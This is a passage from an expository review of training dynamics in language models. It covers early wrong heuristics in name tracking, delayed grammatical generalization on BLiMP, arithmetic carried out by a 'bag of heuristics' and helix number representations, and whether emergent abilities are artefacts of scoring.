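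The roles of individual heads are less permanent. When Dahiya and Blondin neutralized the same copying heads later in training, doing so helped much less and no longer consistently. In the original 160-million-parameter model, a related test showed that these heads eventually became useful as a group. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that one head in this model began copying names at around 4 billion training tokens and suddenly stopped at around 30 billion, while other heads took over and the overall method stayed the same.

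Similar turnover occurs in heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked these heads in three models of about a billion parameters. Of all the heads in the early or final groups, only about a third were in both. Some of the heads that stopped copying now attended mainly to the start of the text and were no longer needed for this task. Others had become detectors of repeated words, and removing those still did damage.

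### Larger models and other tasks

The dip also occurs in models with well over a billion parameters. Pythia models with 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters fell to 32.3% and 42.0% at step 2,000, and disrupting the second mention helped them at that point but harmed them at the end of training. OLMo-1B, from a different model family, scored 43.7% at an early checkpoint and 100% when finished. In two separately trained GPT-2 models, the future suppressing head had almost no effect at step 1,500, when both models favoured the wrong name, but was important by the end. However, Dahiya and Blondin identified the copying heads only in Pythia models of up to a billion parameters. Copying plausibly explains the dip in larger models and other families, but nobody has tested this as directly.

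Other tasks gave mixed results. In one, the model is given the capitals of two countries and must then repeat the first. Accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then reached 91.7%. In another, the model must give a plausible end date for a war that began in 1723. Two of the three models were below chance at step 1,000, but the 410-million-parameter model was already at 55.3%. Subject-verb agreement with a distracting noun showed no such reversal, although *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that Pythia-1B changed which head it mainly used for agreement during training. A stage with a harmful rule is therefore common enough to look for, but not every skill goes through one.

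The best evidence from much larger models concerns a different kind of question, such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* that small models first chose whichever country had appeared more often in their training data. This heuristic is reasonable because countries that people write about more tend to be larger. The models then began choosing by position, for example always naming the first country, which is right exactly half the time if the test includes each pair in both orders. They used the countries' actual sizes only later. The stages came in the same order in OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, though not every stage appeared for every task and model size.

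Chan and colleagues inferred these stages from the models' answers, without altering the models' internal parts, so their evidence about mechanism is weaker than the evidence from the name task. Their results also suggest that the early heuristic weakened but did not disappear, because late in training their small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the country mentioned more often. Heuristics in arithmetic can persist in a similar way.

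### Why the wrong rule comes first

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why Pythia learns copying before suppression. Suppression may be useless until there is some copying to suppress, or the order may come from how often each pattern occurs in the training data.

Their experiments with artificial data show that the second explanation could work. They trained tiny models on sequences of three symbols. In 90 to 98% of the examples, the right answer was to repeat the last symbol. In the rest, the first and last symbols matched and the right answer was the middle one. All ten runs fell below chance on the rarer kind of example. When Chan and colleagues also changed the data so that different countries were mentioned about equally often, the early preference for familiar countries became much weaker. Both results fit with language models' early reliance on common word sequences, since learning a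 frequent pattern improves predictions more than learning its exceptions does.

Training on more examples of the exception can remove the stage where the model follows the wrong rule, but it doesn't guarantee a better result. Dahiya and Blondin trained small language models on ordinary text mixed with different amounts of the name task, then tested them on names that weren't in the task examples. The main runs went as follows.

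| Share of sequences from the name task | Dip below chance and recovery? | Final accuracy on new names |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No, stayed below chance | 28.3% |
| 5% | Yes | 90.3% |
| 15% | Yes | 91.0% |
| 30% | No, above chance from the first check | 75.7% |

All three models trained on the task reached 100% on the names in their task examples. The model that did not go through the dip did worst on new names, perhaps because it had relied more on the names it had seen.

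## Grammar and benchmark skills during pretraining

The simplest way for a language model to predict the next word is to favour common words such as "the", whatever the context. It does better by favouring words that often follow the previous word, and better still by using the last three or four words. These heuristics all miss much of grammar, because the noun a verb must agree with may be ten words back.

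### From common words to longer sequences

Models learn the frequencies of single words first, then those of progressively longer word sequences. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested 1,418 checkpoints on about 78,000 words in ordinary sentences that were not in the training data. They compared the probability each checkpoint gave a word with the probability suggested by simple counts of the model's training text. The match with single-word frequencies peaked first, then the match with word pairs, and so on up to sequences of five. This order held in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. It also held in Mamba and RWKV, two non-transformer designs, though those models had at most 169 million parameters.

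Early in training, when single-word frequency influenced a model's predictions most, heuristics based on three quantities accounted for 86 to 98% of the variation in those predictions: a word's frequency, its probability after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context. That share later fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half. During this later period, the largest models also began to outperform the smaller ones on benchmarks, which suggests that they had begun to use more complex cues.

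An earlier experiment showed language models coming to rely less on the simple token statistics they learn first. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated two kinds of nonsense text. In one, they drew tokens at random according to their frequency in Pythia's training data. In the other, each token depended only on the one before it. The Pythia models' loss on this text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The rise suggests that the models' predictions had begun to depend on more than simple counts. The later fall probably came from a new ability to infer the pattern from the preceding text, since by then predictions improved as the passage went on.

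Belrose and colleagues found a similar early stage in image classifiers. They altered images so that the pixels' averages and correlations matched those of a different category. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned over 40% of the altered images to that other category, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Later in training, the networks made this mistake much less often.

Researchers call this tendency to learn simple patterns first simplicity bias. Biderman and colleagues point out that the bias may instead be towards frequent patterns, which in natural data are often simple too. If the bias is towards simplicity, a model should learn a simple but rare pattern early, whereas if it is towards frequency, the model should learn that pattern later.

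Later training reduces the influence of word frequency, the crudest statistic models learn, but doesn't remove it. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that a single direction in a model's internal activity encodes how common each word is. In Pythia, this encoding was absent before training and formed within a few thousand steps. It is also present in finished Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Michaelov and colleagues found that late in training, models still give common words a higher probability than the preceding words suggest.

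### Familiar phrases before unfamiliar ones

BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, has 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence and a slightly different one with an error, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

The original grokking experiment compared equations in the training set with equations outside it. Pretraining doesn't divide test questions this way, so Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) created a similar division in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. From each sentence in a pair, they took the shortest run of words that contained both the word that differed and the context needed to judge it, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches". They counted the pair as exposed if either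 phrase appeared word for word in their models' training text, and as unexposed otherwise. For an unexposed pair, the training text might still have contained many other phrases that followed the same rule.

They trained models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters on web text for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. For each set, they found the first checkpoint with at least 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and the first with at least 80% on the unexposed pairs. The lag is the difference between the two.

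A lag could also arise by chance from the way the pairs were divided. To check this, Muckatira and colleagues redivided each set at random 1,000 times per run, keeping the two groups the same size, and measured the lag each time. They counted a real lag as significant if less than about 5% of the random divisions produced one at least as long. The three runs of the 60-million-parameter model gave these results:

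| Kind of grammar | Lag in each run (steps) | Significant runs |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, first set ("this sketch") | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner and noun, second set | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, first set ("Paula references") | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, second set ("students perform") | 300, 900, – | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms ("the mushroom went bad") | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
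| Sentences with "there" ("there is soon to be") | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

In the run with no figure, accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. The other two model sizes generally showed a lag too. On most sets, the 35-million-parameter model reached 80% on unexposed pairs sooner than the 130-million-parameter model. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that limited capacity may force small models to find general patterns earlier. But the largest model was also trained with half the learning rate, which could explain the difference.

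These results show that early grammatical ability is somewhat narrow, because it works better on familiar phrases. They are weaker evidence that the models memorized phrases first and learned a rule later, because the two groups of pairs were improving at the same time, though at different speeds. At step 500, accuracy was between 60 and 70% on all five sets that showed a lag, and the typical run had not yet reached 80% on the unexposed pairs of any of them.

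Word frequency may explain part of the difference in speed. A phrase that occurs in 200 million tokens of web text probably contains more common words than one that does not, and models may take longer to learn how to use rare words. Random divisions cannot rule this out, because they mix common and rare words evenly. A better control would compare exposed and unexposed pairs with equally common words. The exposure label is also rough, because a pair counted as exposed even if its phrase first appeared after the model had learned to judge the pair correctly.

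One result does look like an early wrong rule. Muckatira and colleagues report that accuracy on the first determiner-noun set, apparently for the unexposed pairs, rose from 17% at step 200 to 90% at step 2,000. At step 200, the model consistently preferred the wrong answer, as it did in the name-tracking dip. It may have been choosing the more common form of the noun, but nobody tested that.

Muckatira and colleagues also looked for changes inside the models. In the determiner-noun example, one attention head at first attended mostly to "Raymond" when processing "sketch", and later attended more to "this". They did not alter these heads, so the shift in attention may have accompanied the improvement without causing it.

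Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had found stronger causal evidence in BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). Some of BERT's attention heads abruptly began to focus on grammatically related words, and accuracy on BLiMP rose soon afterwards. Penalizing this kind of attention throughout training prevented the rise in accuracy. Penalizing it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers concluded that attention to grammar competes with another useful strategy, which would mean that a model can adopt a method too early even if it eventually needs that method.

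### The grammar sets that dropped out

All five kinds of grammar in the main analysis by Muckatira and colleagues show a lag, partly because of how they selected the sets. Of BLiMP's 67 sets, they excluded 19 that the model learned almost immediately and 27 on which it never reached 80% accuracy. They dropped six more because the error depended on the whole sentence, which left no shorter phrase to search for. They also required at least 100 exposed pairs and eventual accuracy of 80% on the unexposed pairs, which left six sets. They then removed the second determiner-noun set because it had no lag.

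Only the last selection step directly required a lag, and Muckatira and colleagues report the set that failed it. Five out of six is therefore a fair count for sets where they could measure a lag, but it does not show how common delayed generalization is across grammar. On the 19 easy sets, the model may have generalized immediately, or the lag may have been too short to detect with checkpoints 100 training steps apart.

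The filters may also have removed cases where the ability stayed narrow, because the study required success on unfamiliar phrases within 2,000 steps. On one excluded set, which tested determiners with irregular nouns, accuracy on unexposed pairs peaked at 54%. The study cannot show whether accuracy in such cases would have improved much later in a longer run or not at all.

### Delayed benchmark gains in OLMoE

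*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for delayed generalization in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. Its layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. The study used ten evenly spaced checkpoints and 10,000 samples of training text from each of four fields: mathematics, code, commonsense and chemistry.

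They counted a sample as memorized from step t if, at that checkpoint and every later one,

loss ≤ ε  and  |loss − final loss| ≤ δ.

The first condition requires the loss to be low, and the second requires it to have settled. δ was set to 0.05, and ε was chosen separately for each field so that 20 to 25% of the samples qualified before the final checkpoint.

This is a weak test of memorization. In one check, Li and colleagues varied the threshold ε from 1.5 to 2.0, values at which a sample can qualify as memorized even if the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of only 14 to 22%. OLMoE was also trained on most of its text about once, so its loss on a sample could settle before it had trained on that sample. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization.

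They tested the checkpoints on benchmarks and grouped the questions by when the model began to answer them reliably. They then matched each group of training samples with a group of questions on similar subjects. In four mathematics pairings, benchmark accuracy rose well after the training loss had levelled off, and the delay was longer for samples memorized later. Mathematics and code also required many more memorized samples than the other two fields before accuracy began to climb. The model began to generalize at different times for different groups of questions.

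The method produces part of this pattern. If a group contains only questions that the model began to answer reliably at a certain step, accuracy on that group will jump around that step whatever the cause. Li and colleagues also focused on samples memorized early, because these left more checkpoints to study afterwards, and this choice makes long delays more likely.

Muckatira and colleagues raise two other objections. Li and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it, because the raw checkpoints were poor at following instructions. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The late gains may therefore not come from pretraining alone. The fine-tuning data for mathematics consisted of mathematics problems, so a later checkpoint might have scored better because it learned more from them. Doubling the size of the LoRA additions hardly changed the study's main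 correlations in the one field where they tried it, but that does not show what would have happened without fine-tuning.

The other objection is that Li and colleagues identified memorization from training loss alone, without held-out examples from the same source, so they could not show that OLMoE fitted its training text before it could predict similar new text. When a model is trained on its data only about once, there may be little difference between fitting that data and predicting similar new text.

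The study's findings about routing do not depend on fine-tuning. For each training sample, Li and colleagues listed the experts the model used most in each layer, then counted the changes needed to turn one sample's list into another's. Early in training, these lists, or routes, were nearly the same for most samples. The routes diverged as the model memorized individual samples, then became more alike again within each field, even though the loss on those samples had already settled. Routes for mathematics and code did not steadily converge with each other, which suggests that the model was developing shared processing for related material.

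Within each field, benchmark accuracy was higher when routes were more similar. The correlation between route distance and accuracy ranged from −0.93 to −0.98, while training loss did not reliably predict accuracy. But with at most ten checkpoints, any two quantities that change steadily over time will correlate strongly, and Li and colleagues did not alter the routes to test whether accuracy would change too. Their results show that the model kept reorganizing after its loss had settled, but not that it had relied on a fragile method before then.

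Researchers can avoid fine-tuning by putting worked examples in the prompt. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, testing models of up to 13 billion parameters on 91 simple tasks. Tasks reached a fixed accuracy in a similar order across models, with an average correlation of 0.81, and copying came first. In 54 of 76 cases, a task that combined simpler skills appeared no earlier than the last of those skills. The order was much less consistent when they measured each model against its own best score. A fixed threshold shows when a model can do a task, but not whether it is using a crude method or a general one.

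### When training data decide the rule

English speakers turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, which gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This rule depends on the sentence's structure. A rule based only on word order would move the first auxiliary, which gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In many simpler sentences, both rules give the right answer.

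Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers on questions where the two rules agree and tested them on questions where the rules differ. The models also learned to copy statements unchanged, and the researchers varied those statements. When no copied statement had a clause between its subject and verb, all 50 runs failed to learn the structural rule. When every copied statement had one, as in the unicorn sentence, the runs strongly favoured the structural rule. Every run scored 100% on new questions like those in training.

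This is evidence that models do not always learn surface rules before structural ones. Qin and colleagues argue that the late switch seen in earlier studies of this task happens when some of the training data favour the surface rule and some favour the structural one. Without that mix, a model learns one of the rules directly, and it may be the wrong one. In that case, more training would probably not make the ability robust.

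When the researchers mixed the two kinds of statement, some runs' accuracy on the test questions kept swinging up and down, while their accuracy on ordinary questions remained stable. The other runs settled at either 0% or 100% on the test questions, and with some mixtures the random starting point determined which.

The results also depended on the number of sentence structures among the copied statements. With fewer than five, models applied the structural rule to those structures but not to new ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 structures and reliably produced the structural rule with 50 or more. These experiments used an artificial language with a vocabulary of 72, so the numbers should not be applied to ordinary text.

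Later work shows that a network's design also affects whether it favours structural rules. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025), transformers with an added stack, a form of memory suited to nested clauses, favoured these rules more than standard transformers did, though the results varied by task. Preliminary training on artificial sequences has been less successful at improving grammar. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports gains of 1.7 to 1.9 points on other benchmarks across three runs, but the effect on the grammar benchmark BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

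Whether ordinary language models are as unstable as those of Qin and colleagues depends partly on what researchers measure. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three runs across 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and experimental configuration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst run was only 0.02. That scale compresses differences below chance, so a run at 0% and another at 50% would be only 0.07 apart. But a split between 0% and 100% would still produce a large gap, so such splits must have been uncommon. Benchmark scores can be less stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences between runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when the models were trained on the same data in the same order.

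Model size also affects whether runs end up alike. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of separate runs quickly became similar early in training, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, while smaller ones never did. Some of the inconsistency in small-model experiments may therefore come from the models' size.

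## Arithmetic in language models: heuristics that persist through training

The small networks that learned modular addition were trained on nothing else, and ended up with one method that worked on nearly every sum. Language models pick up arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models did arithmetic using a large collection of narrow rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than a general method. In the one model they followed through training, these rules already accounted for the correct answers at the earliest checkpoint they examined, and no other method had replaced them by the end.

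### How a model answers 226 − 68

Most of the study concerns how Llama3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, answers short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model receives each number up to 1,000 as a single token rather than as separate digits, so it has to produce the answer, 158, in one step.

The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the model involved in arithmetic. For all four operations, the same three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position where the answer will appear. From the middle of the model onwards, neurons at that position build up the answer. For each operation, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough to account for most of the model's performance.

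Most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to a particular digit or remainder. Each neuron adds a little to the scores of some answers, and the contributions add up:

score of an answer = sum over neurons of (the neuron's activity × how strongly it promotes that answer)

In a simplified version with three rules of equal weight, the votes for 226 − 68 would look like this:

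| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Has 5 in the tens place | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The number 158 is the only one that satisfies all three rules, although each rule alone allows other answers. Applying a rule doesn't require doing the full subtraction. For example, a neuron can promote answers ending in 8 by responding whenever the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 8.

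An automated test matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one pattern. A neuron passed if there was at least 60% overlap between the prompts that activated it most and the prompts that fit the pattern. The test tried hundreds of patterns, so some matches may be loose. The removal experiments are therefore better evidence.

### Removing the rules

In the first experiment, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons matched to one pattern, such as an even first number, then tested the model on 100 prompts that fit the pattern and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it generally fell less on the others. A partial drop is expected if the rules vote on the answer, because the remaining rules still favour the right one.

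In the second experiment, the researchers silenced neurons from several patterns that fit the numbers in each prompt. This lowered accuracy far more than silencing the same number of neurons whose patterns did not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The numbers in a question are therefore enough to predict which neurons the model needs to answer it.

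The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that fit the prompts it got wrong, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. The model had rules for these questions, but they were too weak or did not respond when they should have.

### From step 23,000 to the end of training

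To see whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, the researchers examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At each checkpoint, neurons that would keep the same role until the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. The other neurons gradually became less important. Silencing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, which makes it unlikely that a second method was working alongside the heuristics.

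The model seems to accumulate and refine heuristics rather than switch to a general method. But Nikankin and colleagues examined nothing before step 23,000, the first checkpoint at which they considered the model's arithmetic good enough to study. By then it had trained on about 48 billion tokens, 16% of the total. In the name-tracking task, the stage with the wrong rule was at its worst around step 2,000. The model could have passed through a similar stage in arithmetic, or a period of memorizing sums, before step 23,000.

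Pythia-6.9B also never became dependable at arithmetic. These are the finished models' accuracies on numbers up to 300:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| Llama3-8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama3-70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |

The division scores overstate the weaker models' ability, because the test ignored remainders and half of the questions had the answer 0. So the training history shows heuristics persisting in a model that stayed unreliable. It cannot show what happens when a model's arithmetic becomes reliable during training.

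The evidence on dependable models comes from the two Llama models. Llama3-70B got at least 97% of the additions, subtractions and multiplications right, yet silencing the neurons whose rules fit a question had the same kind of effect as in Pythia and GPT-J, but stronger. Many narrow rules can together be very accurate without forming an algorithm, a single procedure that treats every input the same way. A model's behaviour can therefore become robust over a range of questions while still relying on the same kind of mechanism.

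The difference should matter most outside that range. Long subtraction works on numbers of any length, while a rule about answers between 150 and 180 doesn't help with larger answers. Nikankin and colleagues compare this to a 2024 study by jylin, JackS and others, which found that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also relied on many heuristics. A fixed set of such rules could cover all of Othello, because the board has only 64 squares, but it could not cover all of arithmetic.

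### Numbers on a coil

Other researchers have found more structure in how models handle numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on addition relied on wave-like patterns in its representations of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which they had fine-tuned.

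They describe the representation as a helix, like a number line wound into a coil. The distance along the coil gives a number's size, and the angle around it repeats, so that 7, 17 and 27 line up. The full version has one straight direction and four circles, so it describes a number *a* with nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To test this description, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replaced the model's activity for that number with activity from the original sum. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Substituting the nine-value reconstruction instead raised it by 7.21, 86% as much. A polynomial with the same number of terms produced 37% of the increase from the original activity.

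Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by rotation, much as the modular addition networks do. In their account, attention heads bring together the coils for the two numbers, layers 14 to 18 build the coil for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They could not work out how the model combines the two coils, the step that would make this an algorithm. They also accept that this could be one method among several. The coil for the sum influenced the answer less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Llama3.1-8B was also the most accurate, getting 98.0% of sums of numbers below 100 right, while the other two got about 80%.

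Wave patterns alone are weak evidence of how a model does arithmetic. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in simple counts of how often each number appears in text. The peaks were strong in an LSTM, an older type of network, but a simple classifier did no better than chance at identifying a number's last digit from the network's representation. With a transformer trained on the same text, the classifier was right about 87% of the time. This objection applies less to Kantamneni and Tegmark's results, because the two researchers changed the model's activity and measured the effect on its answers.

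Fu and colleagues also followed their transformer through training. The waves and the classifier's accuracy both rose smoothly, without the sudden jump seen in grokking. The run lasted only 10 billion tokens, so it covers a stage that the Pythia study skipped. However, the model was much smaller, and the results concern representations of numbers rather than arithmetic itself. Fu and colleagues also trained models only on sums up to 999, repeating roughly 500,000 examples about 1,000 times. One run grokked, but another with the same settings never generalized. This fits the earlier evidence that delayed generalization depends on a small training set.

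### Rough size, last digit and separate digits

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition along two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its exact last digit. A review of the paper describes one component that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

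Two such partial results can determine an exact answer. If the rough path narrows 36 + 59 to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and the other path gives a last digit of 5, only 95 fits. The researchers traced these paths in a more readable substitute for the model, then tested their conclusions on the model itself. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they treat their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, but not that the model always uses it.

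Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, while Llama 3 8B was computing 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activity of the units group with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773. The model's answer changed to 573, with the units digit of the second sum and the tens and hundreds digits of the first. Across 200 pairs of sums, such replacements changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates in the 70-billion-parameter model were about half as high.

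Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence of a structured process that goes beyond heuristics. But the groups together included about 60% of the neurons per layer in Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The main experiments also left out sums with carries, where one digit depends on another.

### Whether these accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same activity at different levels. A neuron that follows a wave of period 10 in the sum is most active when the sum ends in a particular digit, so the test used by Nikankin and colleagues could label it a last-digit heuristic. A wave of period 2 would look like a rule about even numbers, and position along the coil could supply rules about ranges. Nikankin and colleagues argue that the waves are part of a larger mechanism and that some heuristics depend on them. The two paths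 in Claude resemble range rules and last-digit rules working together.

The main disagreement is about how the model combines the pieces. If one operation takes any two numbers and produces the coil for their sum, the model has something close to an algorithm, even if its execution is noisy. If the result depends on many separately learned associations, the model has a bag of heuristics built on well-organized representations. Imperfect accuracy doesn't show which one the model has, because a noisy algorithm also makes mistakes.

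The range of numbers on which the method works is more informative, and it makes GPT-J look less like a model with an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's representation of numbers changes sharply at 100, and they fitted their coil only to numbers below that. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums of those smaller numbers right, but only 23% in the test with numbers up to 300. The prompts also differed, so the range of numbers may not explain the whole gap. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

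### Where the errors fall

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The model receives numbers one digit at a time. It writes its answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate the carry into each digit before writing the digits further right.

Their explanation is that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. The quantity carried into the hundreds place is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to 1. If the last number is 184 instead, the quantity is 1.99. The correct carry is still 1, but a slight overestimate turns it into 2, and the answer becomes 799 instead of 699.

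Wen and colleagues fitted this model to the errors and estimated the noise at about 0.05. With that much noise, the chance of a wrong carry is practically zero at 1.51 and about 42% at 1.99. Actual errors rose near whole numbers as predicted, and the fitted curve explained 80% of the variation in error rates. They also computed each digit from the column sum and carry read from the language model's activity, and got 86.7% of digits right. Using the true carry instead raised this to 96.0%, so estimating the carry was the main source of error.

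These failures occur systematically on sums with near-borderline carries. Random test questions contain few such carries at any one digit position, so a model could score well on them and still be brittle on questions chosen to have many.

A model's accuracy can depend as much on the format of a question as on its numbers. *All for One* (2025) points out that the original study covered only bare expressions with two numbers. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, got 21.0% of multiplications right as symbols and 73.3% as code. The 8-billion-parameter model got 75.4% right as symbols and 96.9% as code.

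Even so, many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the model has the right neurons in both formats but sometimes fails to activate them properly. That is plausible, but these late neurons directly promote particular answers, so copying their activity partly copies the answer itself. The experiment shows that the model can use the same neurons in the failing format, but not why it failed to activate them properly.

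### Written working and calculators

A model that writes out its working can add column by column, as people do on paper. Each step involves only a few digits and a carry that is already written down, so the model doesn't have to estimate the carry in advance. The whole procedure can be an algorithm even if the model still uses heuristics for each step. Written working can therefore make a model more accurate even if the mechanism inside the network hasn't changed.

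A model that writes out steps does not necessarily rely on them. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Dutta and colleagues earlier found that models follow the written steps and use shortcuts at the same time, with the two paths merging in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues saw a similar mixture when the model wrote no steps. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached Austin partly by identifying Texas first and partly by a more direct association.

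A model with a calculator does not need to do arithmetic internally, provided that it uses the calculator at the right time. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tests this choice with questions that range from 20 + 20 to calculations with numbers between a billion and a trillion. The size of the numbers is a sensible but incomplete guide to difficulty. If the errors in Qwen3-4B are typical, two sums of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty because one has a borderline carry, and a model that judges difficulty by length would skip the calculator for both.

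## Abilities that appear suddenly in some training runs and not in others

Pythia-6.9B's arithmetic heuristics developed gradually, but other abilities have seemed to appear suddenly, which would leave little time for a brittle stage. Researchers first debated these jumps when comparing models of different sizes.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored much higher.

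A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that all-or-nothing scoring can produce such jumps. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. For an answer with L digits,

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L  and  average number of wrong digits = L × (1 − p).

The first formula is the one for pass^k, with digits in place of tries. For ten-digit answers it gives these results:

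| Chance of getting each digit right | Average wrong digits | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on whole answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, came from two all-or-nothing measures, exact match and multiple choice. On this account, the small models already had the ability in a very unreliable form.

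Partial credit can mislead too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, a smooth measure of error for multiple-choice questions, because two models that both ignore the question can get different scores. With four options, a model that is always certain of the first option scores 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% gets a better score of 0.75.

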